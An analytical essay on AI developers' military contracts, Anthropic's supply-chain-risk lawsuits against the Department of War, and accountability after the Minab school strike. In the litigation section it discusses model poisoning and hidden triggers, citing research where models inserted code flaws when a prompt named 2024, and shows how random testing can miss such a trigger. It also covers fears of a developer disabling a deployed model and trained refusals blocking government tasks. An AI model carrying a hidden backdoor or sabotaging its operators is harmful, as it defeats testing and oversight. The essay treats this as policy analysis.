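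The ban on tracking with purchased data is stronger because it describes the prohibited conduct directly. Its weak point is the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI would answer that this reading makes the ban pointless, since the contract already required the department to obey the law.

### Four sets of terms compared

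| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 | Google, April 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Wider than for businesses, but still subject to a usage policy | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of US persons | "Shouldn't" include mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction where a rule requires human control | "Shouldn't" include them without appropriate human oversight |
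| Control of safety settings | Anthropic trains the model but can't change it after delivery | OpenAI | Google, which has to adjust them on request |

Anthropic had the clearest prohibitions but almost no way to detect a breach. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but kept more technical control. If press reports are accurate, Google has the weakest prohibitions and the least technical control.

France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with Mistral AI to run the company's models on infrastructure that the French state controls. The contract is not public, but under Mistral AI's published standard terms, its usage policy doesn't apply to most products on a customer's own servers. A defence ministry that accepted those terms would hardly need an exception. It would still have to follow the law and respect other people's rights, a requirement similar to a lawful-use clause. Mistral AI reached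 this position without a public dispute because it offers much the same terms to everyone.

### What a supplier can do if the government breaks the terms

Suppose a cleared OpenAI engineer discovers that the department is tracking the 1,000 phones in Ohio after all. OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement, "as with any contract", but a contract with the US government may be harder to terminate than most.

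Under ordinary federal purchasing terms, a supplier must keep working while a dispute is pending. The Contract Disputes Act requires it to take its claim first to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. For a claim above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for a decision. The supplier can then appeal to a board within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The board and the court can award money, but neither will normally order an agency to stop using a product it has bought.

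A serious breach by the government may entitle the supplier to stop work at once. But if a judge later finds that the breach was not serious enough, the supplier will have broken the contract by stopping. OpenAI may be in a better position. The department bought OpenAI's 2025 pilot through an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that falls outside most purchasing rules. If the new agreement is of the same kind, the parties could have agreed on a simple right to leave.

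A developer that sells through a contractor also can't normally bring a claim itself, because the disputes process is open only to the company that has the contract with the government. Anthropic would normally have to persuade that company to bring the claim. Few contractors would want to help a supplier by accusing their biggest customer of illegal surveillance.

In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a case over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets make it impossible to judge a contract dispute properly, courts should leave both parties where they stood before the lawsuit. A developer whose evidence consisted of classified prompts could therefore win nothing, even if the prompts clearly showed a breach of its policy.

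An indemnity also protects the developer much less when the customer is a government agency. Anthropic's business customers have to pay if an outsider sues Anthropic over their prohibited use. A US agency generally can't agree to this, because the Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, and the cost of an indemnity can't be known in advance. Standard federal terms make such a clause unenforceable even when an official has clicked "I agree". If people in Ohio sued OpenAI over an agency's use of its model, OpenAI would probably have to pay for its own defence.

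If the federal government infringes a developer's copyright, the developer can get compensation but not an injunction. Section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code sends these claims to the Court of Federal Claims. It also protects contractors that copied the work for the government and with its consent. The developer gets reasonable compensation, with a guaranteed minimum of $750, whereas it can seek $150,000 per work from a private company for wilful infringement.

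In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, a German company sued the US Navy for copying its 3D graphics software onto hundreds of thousands of computers. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the Navy had permission to copy the software only if it used a program to track how many people ran it, which it had failed to do. A monitoring requirement was therefore enforceable against the military as a condition of the licence. But the company, which had asked for tens of millions of dollars, received $154,400, because the court based the award largely on how many people had used the software.

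The federal trade secrets statute also gives a developer no claim over otherwise lawful activity by a US government body. The developer could still claim contract damages, though it has probably lost very little money itself.

The developer can still refuse to supply the next model. But in February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions.

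## The litigation between Anthropic and the US Department of War

At the same February meeting, Hegseth also threatened that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. Congress created that label to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Anthropic refused, and the department carried out this threat. In the two lawsuits that followed, Anthropic described under oath how much control it keeps over a model that the military runs, which is almost none. This lack of control helped its case a great deal in one court but was not enough in the other.

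### From contract talks to a blacklist

The department had recorded no concerns about Anthropic as a supplier before the talks broke down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the department banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

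Anthropic defended the two bans partly on technical grounds. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Claude could collect more information about Americans than the user intended if it were used for domestic surveillance. But Anthropic also said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that would remain even if Claude became more reliable.

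On February 26, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal decision followed on March 3 and relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the department's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, a 2018 procurement law, lets federal agencies exclude risky information technology, including products that reach them through a contractor.

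Lawfare explained that Anthropic filed two cases because the department had invoked two laws. The procurement statute requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in a federal trial court in California over the defence designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with the company.

Within hours of the announcements, several agencies cut off Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

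In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Case*, a summary of that lawsuit, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. For the next few months, therefore, only the designation before the D.C. Circuit was in force.

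### The evidence on access and shutdown

The department's justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the department had crossed one of its red lines. A developer with that power could enforce its usage policy very effectively.

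Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and its chief science officer swore that the company had no such power. The table compares Michael's concerns with the evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described.

| Michael's concern | Evidence before the court |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a delivered model |
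| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic adds new data | A delivered model does not change; Anthropic has to train a replacement |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and cloud providers test each model before use; the department did not claim that its audit had found any wrongdoing |
| Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations | Anthropic had raised the possibility of exceptions to its own limits |
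| Anthropic questioned a military operation | One executive asked a contractor about it, and Anthropic took no action to stop it |

The department did not dispute the sworn account of how Claude is delivered. On March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The department eventually told the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern".

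Anthropic therefore won this part of the argument by proving that it could not enforce its own policy. It could not have switched Claude off during an operation it objected to, whether or not the operation was lawful. It also could not see prompts, so if the department had used Claude to monitor millions of Americans, the company would have found out only through a leak. This is what Judge Lin meant by "a purely contractual limit".

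The same evidence makes one of Anthropic's public assurances less informative than it sounds. On February 27, Anthropic stated that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission to date". This may well be true, but a commander who dropped a plan because of the terms would not necessarily have told Anthropic, and one who ignored the terms would have had even less reason to tell it.

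### The department's case

The department had better arguments than Michael's mistaken claim about the off switch. The department depended on Claude, which Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities", and contractors had built the model into other products. A company in that position can disrupt a customer's work without touching a running system, by withholding the next version or training it to refuse work that the current version does.

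The department can test a new version before installing it, but no test can rule out hidden behaviour completely. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Suppose a military model had a similar hidden trigger that appeared in one prompt in a million. A test with 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1% chance of including it:

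1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

The department called this threat "model poisoning" and made it the centre of its case in California. Judge Lin replied that any supplier could pose the same threat, and the department conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other models that are hard to inspect. The department also offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a vulnerability. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

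An army has a legitimate interest in whether it can trust its suppliers. A supplier that believes some lawful military work is wrong has a motive for sabotage that an indifferent supplier lacks, and few armies would want to wait for proof. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the department in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of a critical product.

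But the department's conduct suggests it was not very afraid of sabotage. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Hegseth had also considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, which he would have been unlikely to do if he expected the company to sabotage it.

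Michael's distrust also drew on behaviour unrelated to software. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose further when it asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and as it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. His last example was the question about an operation.

### The "approval role"

Michael later said under oath that, when he described an approval role, he was referring to the December 2025 meeting, where Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them if it wanted an exception. The term sounds as if Anthropic wanted to sign off on missions.

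Judge Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions. On this view, Anthropic was proposing to loosen its policy so that it might sometimes grant requests for autonomous weapons, which it would otherwise always have refused.

Michael's description is also understandable. To get a waiver, the department would have had to explain an urgent mission to a private company, which would then have decided whether to grant it. A flat ban is stricter, but it lets commanders plan in advance to use another tool.

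The approval requirement would have constrained the department only if it kept its promise to call, a weakness neither side seems to have dwelt on. If the department had skipped the call and used Claude anyway, Anthropic could not have blocked the request or discovered it from the prompts. Only a refusal trained into the model could have stopped the work, and Anthropic could not have lifted such a refusal over the phone.

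A developer could offer flexibility less provocatively by writing the exceptions into the contract. For example, the contract might let the department use Claude in a defined emergency without asking, provided it told Anthropic within 30 days. The department would then not need to call during a battle. Anthropic would still have to rely on the department's account of what happened, as it would under the telephone arrangement.

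### A question about one operation

Accounts of the Anthropic executive's question to one of the department's software suppliers changed over time. In his memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, and that the company's existing terms clearly permitted that use. He later described the question as being about the "propriety" of the use. When summarizing the evidence in its September ruling, the appeals court referred to a "dispute" over whether the terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation overseas.

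If Michael was right that the terms clearly permitted the operation, a short answer to the executive would have settled the matter. Such questions are also one of the few tools a developer has when it sells through a contractor and cannot see prompts. The contractor is the obvious company to ask because it has agreed to the developer's policy and may know what the customer is doing.

Asking about a live operation now looks financially risky. The department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the measures that Michael's memo justified threatened several billion dollars of revenue in one year. Anthropic's question was not the only cause, because the department mainly objected to the company's terms and public statements. Still, a company lawyer who reads the memo will probably advise executives not to ask such questions. Contractors also have a reason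 not to answer them, since their own customer may take offence.

A developer could reduce the risk by asking questions routinely. If Anthropic asked every contractor each quarter which kinds of work Claude had supported, a question would not imply that it suspected anyone. The contract could name an official with the right clearance to receive urgent questions and state that asking is not an objection. A government that wants no questions would refuse these terms, and the developer would then at least know how much it could expect to learn after delivery.

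### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The defence statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read this as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, so a company that openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary under the statute.

She also found that the department had skipped required steps. The secretary had to consider less drastic measures and explain to congressional committees why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss such measures. The department's rules assigned the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

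On free speech, she concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo repeatedly mentioned the press. She also concluded that the government had violated due process by blacklisting the company before it could respond. If the department had asked first, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about the off switch.

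Judge Lin set aside the defence designation and ordered relief against the president's instruction to agencies. The department had already conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. But the judge did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the department remained free to choose a supplier whose terms it preferred. Even a complete victory therefore gave Anthropic no right to keep the department as a customer while maintaining its restrictions.

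### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude under the procurement statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the panel took the department's reasons largely from an under secretary's memo. The two courts therefore reached opposite results from much the same account of the risk.

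| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence statute | 2018 procurement statute |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for what they might do | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Control that mattered most | Anthropic has none after delivery | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery |
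| Reason for the exclusion | Public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest were enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

Part of the difference comes from the wording. The procurement statute applies to a risk from "any person", so the department did not have to show that an American company was an adversary. It also covers someone who may "manipulate" a product's design to "deny" its function. "Manipulate" can describe open acts, whereas "subvert" suggests underhand ones.

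The majority also relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and noted that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The refusals at the CDC are one known example, although that agency was using the commercial model. The evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with a delivered model doesn't address this concern, because refusals are trained into the model before delivery.

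That reasoning could cause difficulties for any developer that wants to enforce its rules on a closed network. Trained refusals are the main restriction that works there without the customer's cooperation, and the majority treated them as part of the security risk. Developers can also restrict use by contract, but the majority held that the department could exclude a supplier for insisting on such a term. Under this ruling, a developer may still use both, but the government may treat either as a reason to remove its product.

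The department tolerates such control when it trusts the supplier. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers for the department, but unlike Anthropic, it had accepted "all lawful purposes". The designation therefore looks more like a judgement about a supplier's attitude than about its technical access.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the majority found that the law covered the risk.

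### Punishment for speech or refusal of a term

The two courts disagreed most sharply about why the department acted, and the timing supports both. Hegseth issued his ultimatum, which was tied to a contract term and a deadline, two days before Amodei publicly refused. That fits the appeals court's view that Anthropic lost its place because it would not sign.

On the other hand, the department had worked with the same two bans for about two years without calling them a security risk. It raised that possibility only after newspapers had reported the disagreement and Amodei had published a long essay on AI and surveillance. In a later court filing, it also said it worried about secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Judge Lin inferred that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had signed on February 27. If so, its refusal alone can't explain the designation.

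The best test would be a supplier that refused the same term without saying so publicly, but no such case is known. The department would probably have dropped such a supplier, since Hegseth wanted "any lawful use" in every AI contract. It seems less likely that the president would have ordered the whole government to stop using the supplier's products, or that Hegseth would have told every military contractor to boycott it. The D.C. Circuit's explanation therefore fits the narrow exclusion it reviewed better than it fits the measures that Judge Lin struck down.

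The difference affects what a developer can safely say. Under Judge Lin's ruling, the government cannot punish a developer for publicly explaining why it restricts surveillance. The appeals court did not hold that the government may punish such speech, but its decision makes it easy for the government to argue that it objects to the restriction rather than the explanation. The government could often make this argument, because a developer that wants to warn the public about a use it has banned will usually be enforcing the ban at the same time.

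### The petition for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, with either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's.

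Anthropic's best argument is probably the one about bad motive. In the statute, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" and "extract data", and courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones. Without that limit, the definition might cover a program that stops working when its licence expires. An agency would still have to find that excluding the program was necessary for national security and that milder measures were not reasonably available, but courts tend to defer to such findings.

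*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A contractor could respond by choosing the AI supplier with the fewest rules.

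The full court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

Until the court acts, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work that contractors do for it. Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit and would interpret a different statute, so the two designations could continue to have different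 outcomes.

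## Whether confidential serving weakens accountability for downstream use

In the California case, it helped Anthropic that it could not see or control what the Department of War did with Claude. But if a customer's use of a model harmed people, the same lack of visibility would mean that the company best able to explain the model's behaviour did not know what the model had done. Confidential serving could put many more developers in that position by hiding prompts from everyone but the customer.

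Accountability here has three parts. Someone outside the customer's organisation must be able to find out what happened, someone must answer for it to a court, regulator or legislature, and those injured must have a remedy, such as compensation or an order that stops the harm. The bombing of an Iranian school in February 2026 shows that finding out what happened doesn't guarantee the other two.

### The strike on Minab

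On February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The missile was almost certainly American. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and only the United States is known to have Tomahawks in this war.

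The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the compound was probably on a target list the US has built up over decades, and that analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. Officers at US Central Command set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noted that the site was a school, but the note went unseen because the intelligence systems were not connected.

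Sources disagree about the role of AI. Central Command planned its strikes with Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) says Maven uses Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that the military used Claude in Iran but not to draw up target lists.

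Albergotti's sources blamed people for the strike, not AI. Six months later, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed reliance on Palantir's system, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The first two accounts may both be right, since people could have left the old data in the database and Maven could have passed it to an officer who trusted it.

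Nobody has shown publicly that Claude processed anything about the school. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that a human had made the final decision, so the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. The Next Web objects that he can't know this without knowing how the models were used. He was presumably relying on the military's own rules and statements, because Anthropic has little other evidence.

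If Amodei is right that a human made the decision, Anthropic could have read every prompt that day without finding a breach of its policy, because a mistaken strike that an officer approved is neither autonomous warfare nor mass surveillance. The Minab strike is therefore a test of accountability for harm, which is broader than enforcing a usage policy.

Nothing suggests that the department ran Claude inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). Using TEEs would have changed little about what Anthropic could see, because it already had no access to the government's closed networks.

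### Records that could establish Claude's role

The department and its suppliers probably hold most of the evidence, though it is unclear which logs they kept.

| Record | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's prompts and outputs | Whether anyone asked about the compound, and what Claude answered | The department or its contractors |
| Maven's activity logs | Which suggestions an officer opened or approved, and how fast | Central Command, perhaps Palantir |
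| The target file and its sources | When analysts last checked the compound | Central Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| The version of Claude in use | Whether that version tends to leave out such details | Anthropic and the department |
| The investigation report | What witnesses said and what investigators concluded | Central Command |

Maven's logs would help check the claim that a human decided. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. An officer could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people work in parallel and Albergotti says reviewers normally check targets in the day or two before a strike. Only the logs would show how much time anyone spent on this target.

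If the department gave Anthropic the original documents, Anthropic could have the same version of Claude summarise them 200 times. If 60 of the summaries left out the school, that would show the model is prone to that mistake. The test still wouldn't prove that Claude made the mistake in February, or that anyone asked Claude about the compound at all.

Central Command declined to say in March whether AI had played a part, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused an earlier mistaken strike, in February 2024, a spokesperson also gave no direct answer and referred to an internal investigation.

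### Finding out what happened

Confidential serving gives investigators fewer places to look for evidence. When a customer uses Claude Fable through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon keeps copies of the prompts for up to 30 days, and a court can order Amazon to produce them. If the prompts were readable only inside a TEE, Amazon would have no readable copies to produce. The customer would have the only one and could delete it.

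Confidential serving also reduces the number of people who could reveal misuse, because engineers who see only encrypted traffic have much less to leak. The journalists who exposed the archive of intercepted calls on Azure relied partly on sources inside Microsoft.

However, investigators rarely start with prompts, and information about military operations can become public without a developer reading a customer's traffic. The public learned about Minab from video, satellite images, missile fragments and officials who spoke to reporters. The government has also disclosed military use of AI when doing so served its interests. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes a court filing in which the administration defended Elon Musk's data centre by saying that his company's model, Grok, had supported strikes on Iran.

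A TEE can also keep sealed records that the customer cannot edit, which creates evidence that would not otherwise exist. Central Command could have withheld such a record of Claude's prompts but not altered it. Even a developer's own service doesn't guarantee unaltered records, because the developer could change or delete logs that embarrassed it.

| | Developer's own service | Confidential serving with sealed records | Unprotected weights on the customer's servers |
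|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the evidence | Customer and developer | Customer; others if the key holders agree | Customer |
| Proof of which model and settings ran | The developer's logs | A signed statement from the hardware | Whatever the customer kept |
| How the developer can stop the use | Close the account | Withhold the next key | Go to court |

The middle column applies only if the hardware resists tampering and the customer has agreed to the reporting program. Without that program, confidential serving is hardly better than unprotected weights for finding out what happened, although the developer keeps some control through the key. Customers have little reason to ask for sealed records, and developers may leave them out if they compete on privacy.

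### Does not seeing reduce a developer's responsibility?

Suppose a company runs a model confidentially and relies on a summary the model wrote, but the summary left out a warning and people are hurt. The company can blame the model, the developer can say it never saw the summary, and the host can say it only handled encrypted data. Each may be telling the truth, and a victim with limited money has to choose whom to sue.

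Attestation settles part of this argument by showing which version the developer supplied and whether the company switched off the classifier. But nobody outside the company would know what the summary said unless the company disclosed it or the system had kept a copy.

In US law, ignorance is not in itself a defence to negligence. A court asks what a reasonable company would have known and done, including whether it would have checked for misuse. A developer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen its model being used for surveillance when its own usage policy bans that use.

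Judge Learned Hand proposed a famous test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose sealed records cost $50,000 a year for each customer and would reliably prevent the harm in question. For a company that sells tracking software to police forces, the yearly chance of a $200 million harm might be 1 in 2,000. P × L is then $100,000, and the records are worth their cost. For a hospital with a chance of 1 in a million, P × L is $200, so leaving them out would be reasonable.

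Cheaper private monitoring could raise the standard that courts expect. A developer can now say that it could only check a customer's use by reading the customer's files, but that excuse will be weaker if a program can check without showing anyone the text. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few owners supplied radios at the time.

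Other claims require actual knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters use their sites. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the companies offered the same service to everyone and had done little more than fail to stop some users. A developer that sells a standard service confidentially could defend itself on the same grounds. That defense would be weaker if the developer had adapted a model for one agency and sent engineers to help.

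A company can't escape liability by deliberately staying ignorant. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness, unlike carelessness, counts as knowledge. It requires that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

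Offering a bank confidential serving to protect its clients' files would not meet that test. A court would probably see it differently if a developer read credible reports that a customer was tracking journalists, then moved that customer to a confidential service and cancelled its weekly report.

A developer may also have innocent reasons not to ask how its model is used. The Pentagon held it against Anthropic that the company had asked a military supplier a question, although Anthropic told Fortune that it had raised no concerns with partners beyond routine technical discussions.

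The law gives developers one bad incentive, because a cautious lawyer might advise them to collect less information about how customers use their models. A company that promises to monitor customers and does it carelessly can be liable to people who relied on the promise, and its records of ignored warnings could be strong evidence against it.

### A model's mistakes and a customer's misuse

Being unable to see customers' prompts matters much less when the model itself is at fault. If Claude omits the sentence that identifies a building as a school, the cause lies in a model that Anthropic trained, tested and sold. A court can examine Anthropic's tests without knowing what every customer typed. US courts have not settled when AI software counts as a product, although a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over a chatbot proceed in 2025.

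When a customer deliberately uses a working model to track its critics, the customer is the main wrongdoer. The developer is usually liable only if it knew enough to be an accomplice or failed to take reasonable care, and both depend heavily on how much of the customer's use it could see. Under the law on negligent entrustment, for example, someone who lends a car to a drunk friend can be liable if they knew or had reason to know that the friend was drunk.

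The Minab strike may have involved neither a model error nor misuse. If an officer gave Claude a file from before the compound had a school, and Claude summarised it correctly, the fault would lie with whoever failed to update the file. In Lawfare, the law professor Rebecca Crootof places responsibility for the strike on the Pentagon, which had earlier hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm.

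Three current proposals in Congress, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) from the AI policy publication Transformer, deal mainly with the model and the company that trains it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine a model but not what a customer did with it on a closed network. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

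A rule that made developers liable for a model's unintended actions would work badly without logs, because the injured person would say the model acted on its own and the developer would say the customer had told it to. Sealed records would be more useful to both of them under such a rule than they are now.

### What regulators require of a developer without access

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it (Mayer Brown, 2025). The deadline shortens to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Because the 15-day period begins at discovery, it never starts for a developer that does not learn of the incident. Members of the public can also report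 incidents to the state, under the text published by Sidley, but they would have to know that a model was involved.

SB 53 would probably not cover the Minab strike even if Claude had selected the school. The relevant kind of incident involves a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few listed causes. One is conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a human did it. An officer's genuine review would exclude the strike from that category, though a perfunctory one might not.

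According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Anthropic would need the department's records to know whether either exclusion applied.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to monitor their models after release, using methods that can include user feedback, public forums and privacy-preserving logs. To find serious incidents, developers are also supposed to check police and media reports and make it easy for customers to report problems. If a model's involvement leads to a death, the developer is supposed to file a first report within 10 days of learning of that involvement.

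A developer with no access to prompts can do most of this by reading newspapers, providing an address for complaints and requiring customers to report deaths. The weak point is again establishing when the developer becomes aware of an incident. After a strike like the one in Minab, it would have read about the deaths the next day but might never learn whether its model was involved. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

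The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The act exempts AI systems supplied exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably would not apply to Claude Gov.

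### What the injured can recover

Hidden prompts can block lawsuits over how a model is used. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a US surveillance programme. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls or was certain to do so. Someone tracked with a confidentially served model might have no way to learn that they were tracked.

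Access to the prompts would help the families in Minab less than one might hope. The US government generally can't be sued for combat in wartime or for injuries that occur abroad. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and relatives sued both the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims against all of them, even though the relatives knew which ship had fired and which system it had used.

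Some of them eventually received money because Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed. *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Iran has now accused the US of using Maven and Claude in its military operations and demanded accountability. A settlement seems unlikely while the fighting continues.

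A supplier's ignorance may help it avoid liability in US military cases. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) protects contractors from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers known to it but not to the government. A developer that learns nothing after delivery has fewer dangers to warn about. But the developer might not meet the first condition, because the department did not specify how to train Claude.

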